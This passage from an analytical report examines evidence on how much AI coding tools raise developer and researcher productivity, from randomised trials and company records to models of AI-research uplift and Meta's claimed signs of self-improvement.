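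TFD also tried to estimate how much the missing data might matter. The largest reduction for any one developer was about 25 percent. If half of all tasks and developers were missing, and these resembled the ones with the largest gains in the sample, the overall reduction would be 20 percent. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a high figure, but the withheld tasks could have included larger gains than any in the sample, like the 20-hour job that AI could do in two. The experiment suggests that AI tools of late 2025 saved these developers some time, but it gives no reliable upper limit on the savings.

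METR is considering several other designs, each with drawbacks. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules, but they cost more per hour of work. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but the task would be less like real work. METR could also have each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

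### Why the trials disagree

The trials differ in almost every part of their design, as the table shows.

| Trial | Period and tools | Developers and work | What chance decided | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | May–June 2022; Copilot | 95 freelancers; one small new program | Who had the tool | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | September 2022–December 2023; Copilot | 4,867 company developers; ordinary work | Who got access, or when | 26% more pull requests |
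| Paradis and colleagues | June–July 2024; Google's completion and editing tools | 96 Google engineers; one task in unfamiliar code | Who used AI | 21% less time |
| Becker and colleagues | February–June 2025; mainly Cursor with Claude | 16 open-source developers; tasks in their own projects | Which tasks allowed AI | 19% more time |
| METR | From August 2025; newer tools, including agents | 57 open-source developers; tasks in their own projects | Which tasks allowed AI | 18% less time (returning developers), 4% less (new ones) |

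Some of the results are more similar to each other than they look. If pull requests stayed the same size, completing 26 percent more of them in a working week is a 1.26-fold speed-up, almost exactly what the Google trial found. But AI may have made pull requests smaller, and nobody can check this from the published counts.

The largest gain came on the task best suited to AI, writing a basic web server. Becker and colleagues point out that this is unlike most software development, and that the AI's training data probably included many similar programs. The freelancers also had visible tests they could use to check whether they were done. The developers in METR's trial worked on projects with over a million lines of code and had to satisfy reviewers with high standards for documentation, style and design.

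Developers' familiarity with the code may explain the difference better than their general experience. Peng and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both found larger gains for less experienced developers, which fits the slowdown among METR's experts. But AI seems to have helped Google's engineers, who were also experienced. If anything, the more senior ones gained more, though that difference was not statistically significant. Google's engineers were working in code they had never seen, whereas METR's developers knew theirs well. The two trials also used different tools and tasks.

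Combining the trials into a single average would hide these differences. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of programmers' productivity from 2022 to 2025, ten of them randomised. Nine measured time, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (November 2026) concludes that the research gives no single stable answer on whether coding assistants raise productivity in general.

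Completion time also doesn't measure the quality of the result or what the developer learns from the work. At Microsoft, Copilot raised the share of reviewers who approved a pull request by about 10 percent, but at Accenture it lowered the rate at which code compiled successfully by 17 percent. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did a first task more accurately with coding agents but understood the resulting code less well, and were no more accurate when they extended it without the agents. They still preferred to use the agents.

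### The slowdown and the share of AI-written code

AI can write most of a developer's code and still slow her down. For example, a 100-line change might take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, the developer might spend 25 minutes giving instructions, 10 waiting, 70 checking and correcting, and 14 writing the last ten lines. The change would then take 119 minutes, 19 percent longer than by hand, even though AI wrote about 90 percent of it. METR's result is therefore compatible with company reports that AI writes a high share of their code.

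Even when AI speeds developers up, the proportion of time it saves can be smaller than the share of code it writes. At Google in the summer of 2024, AI supplied half of the characters that developers typed or accepted from it, but engineers in the trial, which tested a single task, saved only about a fifth of their time.

The 2025 slowdown is also a poor guide to the tools that developers use at the end of 2026. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that the productivity studies it reviews all examined code completion or chat assistants. METR's first trial is a partial exception, because developers used Cursor's agent mode on 55 percent of the tasks that allowed AI. But Claude Code had only just come out when they did most of that work, and few people had much practice handing whole tasks to an agent. When ten of the 16 developers took part again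 with the tools of late 2025, METR estimated that AI cut their task time by 18 percent, even though the study's design probably hid some of AI's largest gains.

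## Company records and surveys of productivity

Companies can compare what thousands of engineers produced before and after they began using AI, over many months of ordinary work, which few randomised trials can do. But the engineers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the effects of other differences can be mistaken for effects of the tool. Surveys can cover work that is not recorded in a repository, but respondents have to guess what they would have done without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial guessed badly.

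### Google's engineering velocity

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in June 2025, Fridman asked Pichai how worried programmers should be about their jobs. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai said that around 30 percent of Google's code used AI suggestions "or whatever it is". He said a more important measure was engineering velocity, which Google estimated AI had raised by 10 percent across the company. He called that a "massive number" for an organisation with tens of thousands of engineers, and said Google planned to hire more engineers the next year.

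Google has said that it measures velocity as the extra engineering capacity, in hours per week, that AI tools create. For an engineer who works 40 hours a week, a 10 percent gain adds four hours. Nobody can log those hours directly, so Google must estimate them, and it does not appear to have published the calculation.

Google's estimate of a 10 percent gain in productivity could be too high or too low. If Google adds up the time saved on each AI-assisted task, the total will be too high if engineers would not have done some of those tasks by hand, or if the time they saved went into longer reviews by colleagues. It will be too low if it misses benefits that are hard to time, such as understanding unfamiliar code sooner. Google also sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to prefer a high number. But Pichai told Fridman that the productivity gain mattered more than AI's share of code, even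 though the gain was only a third as large. This makes the 10 percent figure more believable than most figures from executives.

When Fitzpatrick repeated the estimate that August, she attributed the gain to AI's help with code reviews, testing and migrations as well as with writing code. The 10 percent therefore includes more than the gain from having AI write 30 percent of Google's code. Google does not appear to have published a newer velocity figure, although the reported share of code written by AI has more than doubled. Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October 2026 Pichai was saying that the share was no longer relevant and that Google now tracked productivity and quality.

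### The Transform Code study

Google's engineers have published a much more detailed estimate for one tool, Transform Code, which makes small code edits from written instructions. Tabachnyk and colleagues compared about 36,000 developers who started using it in 2024 with about 18,000 who had not started by December of that year.

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. If adopters went from submitting 10 code changes a month to 13 after getting the tool, while other developers went from 8 to 9 over the same months, one of the adopters' three extra changes would probably have come anyway. The estimated effect of the tool is therefore two changes a month. The method compares changes in output rather than levels, so it doesn't matter that the adopters were more productive to begin with. But it assumes that the two groups would have gained equally without the tool, which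 nobody can observe.

Adopters submitted an estimated 17.5 percent more change lists a month than they would have without the tool, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15.9 to 19.0 percent. When they left the editor to look something up, the average session was 3.6 percent shorter. The time they spent actively coding each change list, adjusted for size, showed no statistically significant change.

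Before adoption, the output of the two groups had moved in parallel. The result was roughly the same with other statistical methods, and when the researchers left out developers who already used other AI tools. These checks don't rule out a change in a developer's work that coincides with adoption. Tabachnyk and colleagues give the example of a developer who moves from planning a project to writing it. She has more use for an editing tool but would submit more changes even without it, so the comparison would overstate the tool's effect. The effect was largest in the first two months. The researchers suggest novelty as the reason, but a temporary burst of coding would produce the same pattern.

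The result for coding time is harder to interpret. If each change took as much hands-on work as before, developers who submitted 17.5 percent more changes must have spent more time coding in total, unless the changes were smaller. AI may have freed that time by shortening other work, or the developers may have been in a phase with more coding. The researchers got a similar result after leaving out people whose coding time had changed a lot, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

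Even so, 17.5 percent seems too much for this tool to have caused alone. After later improvements, the average user sent it 11 prompts a week, averaging 37 characters each. If 17.5 percent more output is equivalent to seven hours in a 40-hour week, each prompt would have had to save about 38 minutes. The gain also looks large beside Google's velocity estimate. Averaged over all 54,000 developers in the study, it is about 12 percent from one tool, while Google credited all its AI tools together with 10 percent. The two measures are different, and one explanation for the gap is that an extra change list adds less capacity than an average one. Tabachnyk and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the precise size of the increase, though they consider the effect real because it lasted for months.

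### Coding agents in company records

Two studies from July 2026 use company records to examine coding agents. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026, when the company was introducing Claude Code and a similar agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted either agent merged roughly 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise, and the increase lasted through the four months. These engineers had already used Copilot's completion, chat and agent features in their editors for some time, so the 24 percent estimates what the new agents added to those tools.

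Engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests a week had 34 percent higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than those who had created none. An engineer's odds were more than three times as high when over a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it as when none did. Comparing engineers with their own earlier output can account for lasting differences between busy and less busy people, but not for a big project that began just as the team took up agents, so any remaining bias probably overstates the agents' effect. All three authors work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that counting merged pull requests is not the same as measuring the value they deliver.

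*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company for 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools and set no per-person or token limits. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis.

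Output per engineer nearly doubled in April 2026, ten months after the announcement, though the announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept growing with continued use. It reached about 1.5 times the earlier level after the researchers adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. This adjustment may remove too much, since developers who don't use AI can also benefit from colleagues who do. By the end, the company was labelling about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

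Engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to raise the number of pull requests, though they knew the company was tracking it. The additional pull requests were larger than before, and a larger share were new features and bug fixes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Most of the gain came in repositories created since 2022, with very little in older ones. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also took place in old codebases.

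The main bias again comes from developers choosing whether and when to use AI. Early adopters had been far more productive than their coworkers before they used the tools, so He and colleagues compared each person with his or her own past. But a busy month can still raise both AI use and output. The same problem affects a Microsoft study by Heilman and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, in which 16,223 engineers produced roughly 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. He and colleagues are confident that AI raised output, but not of the exact amount. They think their company's gains are better read as an upper bound for the industry because the company is so favourable to AI.

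Results at other companies vary widely. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that in earlier studies with direct records of who used AI, the gain in merged pull requests ranged from a few percent to over 60 percent. They also list small before-and-after comparisons that found no change in commits.

### Review and failures

The additional code has to be reviewed. At the company that ordered a doubling, each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests. Within months, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers reverted merged changes at the same rate as before, and later fixes also stayed flat.

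The flat reversal rate could mean that quality held up even though people read the code less closely, but with twice as many changes, it also means roughly twice as many reversals. The rate only captures faults that someone noticed and considered bad enough to undo the change. It misses code that works but is hard to maintain, so it probably overstates quality.

Anthropic reported a similar problem in June 2026, saying that human code review had become a bottleneck as engineers produced more code. It said an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. The company calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That calculation leaves out the time engineers would have spent on false alarms, so it overstates the net benefit.

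*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the researchers who studied the doubling order, did find longer-term damage to code. It examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Lines added rose by about 28.6 percent on average, but speed rose significantly only in the first two months. Warnings from tools that scan code for likely faults rose by 30.3 percent and the code's complexity by 41.6 percent, and both increases lasted. These results may exaggerate both the benefit and the harm, because a project may adopt a new editor because it is about to grow, and growth brings more code, warnings and complexity with or without AI. The AI models behind Cursor have also improved a great deal since.

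DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, covers far more organisations but relies on what people say about their own teams. Its 2025 report put AI adoption at 90 percent, as He and colleagues note. It associated AI use with faster but less stable delivery, meaning that more releases went wrong and needed repair. A survey like this can't show whether AI caused either result. Well-run teams may adopt AI sooner and deliver software faster, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. The harm could also be overstated if teams under pressure use more AI and break more things.

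### What Anthropic's staff reported

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they reported using Claude in 59 percent of their work and said it made them 50 percent more productive. They recalled using it in 28 percent of their work a year earlier, with a 20 percent productivity gain. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to Claude. They usually worked alongside it and checked what it produced.

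They also estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. This included small tools, documentation, extra experiments and fixes for minor annoyances. If Claude assisted 59 percent of all their work, this new work made up about 16 percent of the total (0.59 × 0.27). If an engineer's output rose from 100 units to 150 and these shares apply to output, about 24 of the 150 units would be new work. The remaining 126 would be work she would have done anyway, a gain of 26 percent. The 24 new units have some value, but she had not thought them worth the time they would have taken before.

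Several features of the survey probably inflated the answers. About half of the respondents had replied to posts on the company's internal chat, and the rest were the 31 percent of people sent a direct message who answered it, so people with strong views of Claude may have been more likely to take part. The answers were not anonymous, since the first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the respondent's name, and all the respondents worked for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Anthropic acknowledges all of this and adds that people may have misremembered the previous year.

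Anthropic's records show that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67 percent when the company adopted Claude Code across its engineering organisation, which Anthropic takes as rough support for the 50 percent figure. But there was no comparison group, so the 67 percent includes the effect of anything else that changed at the same time, such as new staff or new projects. It also overstates the growth in output if pull requests became smaller, and may understate it if they became larger, as they did in the study by He and colleagues.

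Anthropic also responded to METR's first trial, in which AI seemed to slow developers down on some kinds of work. Its staff say they do much of that kind of work themselves, so those who choose well what to delegate could gain from AI even if METR's developers did not. This is plausible, but METR's developers could also choose when to use AI.

The reported gains were much larger by March 2026. In a poll of 130 employees from Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time, as with no AI. The poll asked only about the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, which should have excluded most optional extra work. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases. The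 increase from 1.5 times to four times in seven months is not a reliable measure of progress, because the August figure was an average for engineers and researchers, while the March figure was a median for research teams, who answered a different question. The March estimate is also only half the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer that the company reported for the following quarter.

### Speed and value

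Finishing tasks three times as fast does not necessarily produce three times as much value. METR (2026) asked about both speed and value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and doctoral students (the largest group), 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while three differently worded questions about the value of the work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

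METR attributes the gap to the tasks people choose once AI is available. For example, a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week having AI build a website that would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 156 hours, so she is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth no more than what she would otherwise have done in those four hours, AI has not raised the value of her week. In other cases, AI can add value by making it possible to do work that a person could not have done at all.

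On one of the value questions, respondents also put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The March 2025 figure is close to the speedup that developers in METR's trial believed they had in early 2025, when measurements showed that they had slowed down. The two groups did different work, so this doesn't prove the survey respondents wrong, but it is a reason to suspect that their estimates are too high.

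METR also cautioned that only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and that those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. It looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed gains in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see the resulting work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. One other person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

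METR had also estimated time savings from records of Claude Code sessions instead of asking people to guess. Using sessions from January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff had completed AI-assisted tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because it covers only tasks on which people used Claude Code, and someone who saves 90 percent of the time on such tasks is unlikely to be creating ten times as much value.

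In the survey, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suggests that its staff, who know about the gap between perceived and measured speed, may have corrected for it or overcorrected. It also suggests that their work may differ from other people's, or that they may have less freedom to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean that the other groups' answers were too high. If its staff overcorrected, their own answers were too low, but the survey alone is not enough to tell whether they did.

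## From a share of code to a gain in output

Nobody knows how to convert a share of AI-written code into a speed-up, as Redwood Research pointed out. If AI writes 90 percent of a company's code, its engineers write only a tenth of it, but they don't necessarily work ten times as fast. The speed-up depends on how much of the working week coding used to take, how much faster coding has become, and what the extra code is worth.

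### The time formula

Suppose coding takes a fraction c of an engineer's time and AI makes it g times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The same work then takes (1 − c) + c/g of the original time, so:

Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − c) + c/g)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. AI's share of the code does not appear in it.

Google estimated a 10 percent gain in engineering velocity, or an overall speed-up of 1.10. If coding took 30 percent of its engineers' time, then 0.70 + 0.30/g = 1/1.10, where g is the speed-up in coding, so g is about 1.4. This result is the same whether AI supplied 29 percent of the characters entered, as Google's engineers measured when they counted pasted text, or 71 percent, as they measured when they excluded it.

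The 30 percent is an assumption, and the true figure depends on what counts as coding. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how they had spent the previous five working days. Coding took about 11 percent of their time, debugging 9 percent, code review 5 percent and meetings 12 percent. The survey listed refactoring (reorganising existing code) and writing tests separately, so a broad definition of coding could come closer to 30 percent. Only 8 percent of the developers invited gave complete answers, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive that may have taken time away from coding.

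| Share of time spent coding | Coding speed-up needed for a 10% overall gain | Overall speed-up if coding took no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (coding alone, Microsoft survey) | 5.8 | 1.12 |
| 20% (with debugging) | 1.8 | 1.25 |
| 30% (assumed) | 1.4 | 1.43 |
| 50% (assumed) | 1.2 | 2.00 |

The last column shows why AI can write a very high share of the code while output rises only modestly. For AI to make engineers four times as fast by speeding up coding alone, coding would have to take at least three-quarters of their time.

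AI can also speed up work other than coding, or add to it. If coding takes 30 percent of working time and becomes three times as fast, the work as a whole becomes 1.25 times as fast. If checking the AI's code then takes an extra tenth of the original working time, the overall speed-up drops to 1.11 times.

### When people change what they work on

The formula applies to a fixed list of tasks, but people tend to do more of the tasks that have become quicker. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request, the same work takes her six hours, a speed-up of 1.33, as the formula predicts. If she still works eight hours, split equally between documents and pull requests, she finishes four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI,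 so the speed-up is 1.5.

The gain in the value of her work should be between these two numbers. She could have spent the two hours she saved on more of her old mix of work, so she gains at least 33 percent. But the four extra pull requests are probably worth less to her than the first four, or she would have made time for them before. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, as METR assumes for illustration, it rises by 41 percent. When AI makes pull requests five times as fast, the three figures move further apart, to 1.67 for the old tasks, 2.24 for value and 3 for the new tasks. Time savings on the work people now do therefore become a worse guide to value as AI improves.

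METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that time savings on such tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

One case at Anthropic is hard to classify. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had put off this kind of work, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

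### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic's most striking figure measures the amount of code rather than AI's share of it. The company reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. It also said it does not reward people for the number of lines they write.

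"Typical" is a loose description because the figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few people running many agents could account for much of the increase. The figure covers engineers who build products as well as those who do research.

Some developers think a rise this large is informative despite the faults of the measure. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, argues that there used to be a hard limit on how much production-ready code one person could write, about 200 lines on an incredibly good day and 50 or 60 on most days. An engineer who regularly merges eight times as much working code is doing something that was impossible before, but the increase doesn't show how valuable the code is.

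### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher twice as fast at everything. Doubling the number of researchers would help less, because many research steps have to be done in sequence.

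His simplest model is a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

Research output = C^β × R^(1 − β)

C is the amount of code, R is the output of all other work, and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If code increases M times and R stays the same, then:

Researcher uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Kwa set β at one half because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. He acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. If coding took a third of researchers' time before AI, the uplift is exactly 2, and if it took a fifth, about the share that the Microsoft developers spent on coding and debugging, the uplift is 1.5. His statement that all his models put the uplift above 2 therefore holds only for a β of about one half.

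The Cobb-Douglas model also assumes that researchers keep dividing their time in the same way. Kwa relaxed this with a more general model, in which a number σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how well code can stand in for other work. When σ is below 1, the two are complements: more code helps little unless researchers also do more of the other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and more code can make up for less of the rest. If researchers divide their time in the best possible way, two equations connect the uplift U to the increase in code M and the coding speed-up g:

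U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1 / (σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

With M at 8 and β at one half, each value of σ gives one value of g and one of U.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (strong complements) | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
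| 3 (strong substitutes) | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code and other work are complements, researchers move much of their time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce eight times as much code. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding and need a much smaller speed-up to produce the same amount. The cancellation is partly luck, since it is almost exact when code has increased about 7.4 times (e²), and σ would matter more if the increase were much larger or smaller.

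Kwa also considered a version in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, where mistakes have serious consequences. In this version, the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took 70 percent of coding time before AI, the eightfold total implies that AI makes low-stakes code 13.8 times as fast to produce and high-stakes code 2.4 times. Researchers respond by moving some coding time to high-stakes code, and the value of all their code rises about 5.7-fold instead of eightfold. The uplift is then 2.39. Kwa thinks the low-stakes share was between 30 and 90 percent, which gives uplifts from 2.33 to 2.66.

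### Wordier code

These estimates treat a line of code in 2026 as equal to a line in 2024, but AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa looked for evidence of this in METR's first trial, using the ten developers who had suitable data both for tasks where AI was allowed and for tasks where it wasn't. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95 percent interval). Becker and colleagues made their own comparison, adjusting for how long each task was expected to take, and found 47 percent more code with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. They warned that the extra lines might not add any functionality.

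Kwa's rough central estimate is that AI makes code 1.83 times as long. On that assumption, Anthropic's engineers produced about 4.4 times as much after adjusting for that extra length (8 / 1.83), and the model with low-stakes and high-stakes code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. If AI instead makes code 2.57 times as long, the upper end of the interval, even the simple Cobb-Douglas model gives an uplift of less than 2 (3.1^0.5 ≈ 1.8).

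Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than about half of the eightfold rise, because of when the rise happened. Lines per person were 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the later models did not seem much wordier to him. Even if the first increase, to 2.5 times, were all padding, a 3.2-fold increase would remain, which would mean an uplift of about 1.8. But he concedes that code could become more bloated as researchers stop having time to read it.

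### Low-value code and misspent time

Some of the new code works as intended but adds little to research. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. His models already assume that additional code is worth less and less, so he would lower the estimate further only if researchers produce more such low-value code than the models predict.

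Kwa's models assume that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. He calls this assumption "somewhat dubious", noting that the developers in METR's first trial kept using AI while it slowed them down. People might use AI even when it slows them down because they enjoy it, find it convenient or want to follow company policy.

Data from outside Anthropic suggest that lines of code can increase far more than releases, the finished versions that users can install. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. After 21 to 30 weeks with agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, adopters were producing 8.4 times as many lines as before, relative to the comparison group, almost the same increase as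 at Anthropic. But they made only 2.1 times as many commits, 1.65 times as many pull requests and 1.2 times as many releases.

Wordy code can explain part of the drop from lines to commits, but not the drop from commits to releases, since neither count depends on the number of lines. The figure of 1.2 may understate the gain, because a release can contain more improvements than it used to. It could also overstate the gain if developers adopted agents just as they became busier, though the researchers found that adopting two non-AI tools had much smaller lasting effects. The number of new iPhone apps also rose, from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not grow. Developers may be publishing apps that few people want, or users may need longer to find the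 new apps.

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.25 between code and the human work needed to turn it into finished software. They based the estimate on how gains from code completion shrank between stages, using a model they call highly stylised. Kwa had inferred from the eightfold figure that σ at Anthropic was at least 0.5, since a lower value would require coding to be more than 23 times as fast. The two numbers describe different kinds of work, and research may be more flexible than publishing software. But Kwa's inference depends on researchers using their time well. If they don't, they could produce eight times as much code even though other work holds them back.

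With σ at 0.25 and β at one half, Kwa's equations still give an uplift of about 2.5, but only if coding has become some 270 times as fast and now takes 1.5 percent of researchers' time, which is not believable. If researchers instead still spend half their time coding, produce eight times as much code and do no more of anything else, the same production function gives an uplift of only 1.26. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how much time its researchers spend on coding now and how much they spent in 2024.

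### How much of Kwa's estimate survives

Kwa thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He adds that the total could be higher, because the simple model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8 if AI made researchers' other work even 1.3 times as productive.

Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of one number. Rush wrote that early in the process of AI speeding up AI research, "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". He suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of the rest might be nearly worthless. That leaves roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 in the Cobb-Douglas model. He was also less willing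 than Kwa to set aside the question of which employees the average covers.

Ryan Greenblatt had published a similarly low figure in April 2026, two months before Anthropic released the eightfold number. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he estimated the uplift at about 1.55x, with low confidence. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5x than to the 4x in the company's staff poll.

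Under reasonable assumptions, the eightfold figure is compatible with an uplift between about 1.5 and 3. An uplift near 8 would require AI to have sped up the rest of research almost as much as coding.

### From researcher uplift to the pace of research

More productive researchers do not speed up AI research by the same factor, because they also need computing power for their experiments. Someone who can prepare experiments three times as fast still has to wait for chips to run them on. Greenblatt's estimate of the relationship is:

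Pace of AI research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power for experiments)^0.45

With no change in computing power, Kwa's figure of a 2.8-fold uplift in researcher productivity would multiply the pace of progress by about 1.8, and his central estimate of 2.5 would multiply it by about 1.7. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic's researchers could therefore be more than twice as productive even though the company said in April 2026 that its pace was well short of doubled.

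Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement, and he considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. An uplift of 2.8 would therefore raise the pace by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham describe the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of their own model of AI research.

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. With that split, research that moves 1.8 times as fast makes overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.8 + 1/3). Redwood Research calculates that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 5.3.

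## Meta's "glimpses" of self-improvement

Mark Zuckerberg began his letter of 30 July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, by claiming that in recent months Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable", and wrote that superintelligence, which Meta defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, was "now in sight". The rest of the letter is about what people should use superintelligence for, and he did not mention self-improvement again.

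Zuckerberg did not name the system that had improved. Meta's "AI systems" could be its Llama language models, the models that rank posts and ads, or the tools its engineers use. He also did not say how large the improvement was, how it was measured (by test score or training time, for example), or how much of the work people had done. Without these details, nobody outside Meta could check the claim.

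### Spending, hiring and open models

Meta was spending heavily on AI at the time. *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) lists a $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead the new effort, and offers of hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers at rival laboratories. On an investor call the same day, Meta forecast capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion for the year, about $30 billion more than in 2024, and a similar increase in 2026 (*Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). Susan Li, the finance chief, did not expect generative AI to bring in meaningful revenue in either year.

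Zuckerberg was therefore asking investors to pay now for results that were years away, and early signs of self-improvement would make that easier to accept. He was also trying to recruit researchers. These motives are good reasons to want details about the claim, though they do not make it false.

He also wrote in the letter that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta had let anyone download and run its Llama models. The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI* took the remark to mean that Meta probably would not release its most advanced AI, and the headline of Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* presented this as a decision. But on the call Zuckerberg told an analyst that his thinking had not "particularly changed". He expected Meta to keep releasing leading models, though not everything. He said that some models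 were becoming too large for most people to run, so releasing them might mainly help competitors, and that real superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. His caution is therefore weak evidence that Meta had seen anything alarming in its own systems.

### How the press reported the letter

Live Science wrote that researchers at Meta claimed to have seen AI systems improving themselves "without human input". BGR's *Meta's AI Has Shown Impressively Terrifying Signs Of Self-Improvement* reported that Zuckerberg claimed Meta AI was improving "without the help of any outside influence". Zuckerberg wrote neither of these things, and the additions turn a vague claim into the strongest possible one.

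*Zuckerberg Says Meta Is Now Seeing Signs of Advanced AI Improving Itself*, by Al-Sibai, was more sceptical. Al-Sibai objected that Zuckerberg had given no details and suspected that he wanted readers to imagine immense progress without his having to claim it. The letter did lack details, so that objection to it was fair. But Al-Sibai also wrote that Zuckerberg did not mention the glimpses on the investor call, whereas the official transcript shows that he repeated the same sentences near the start and gave an example later.

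### The agent that changed Facebook's algorithm

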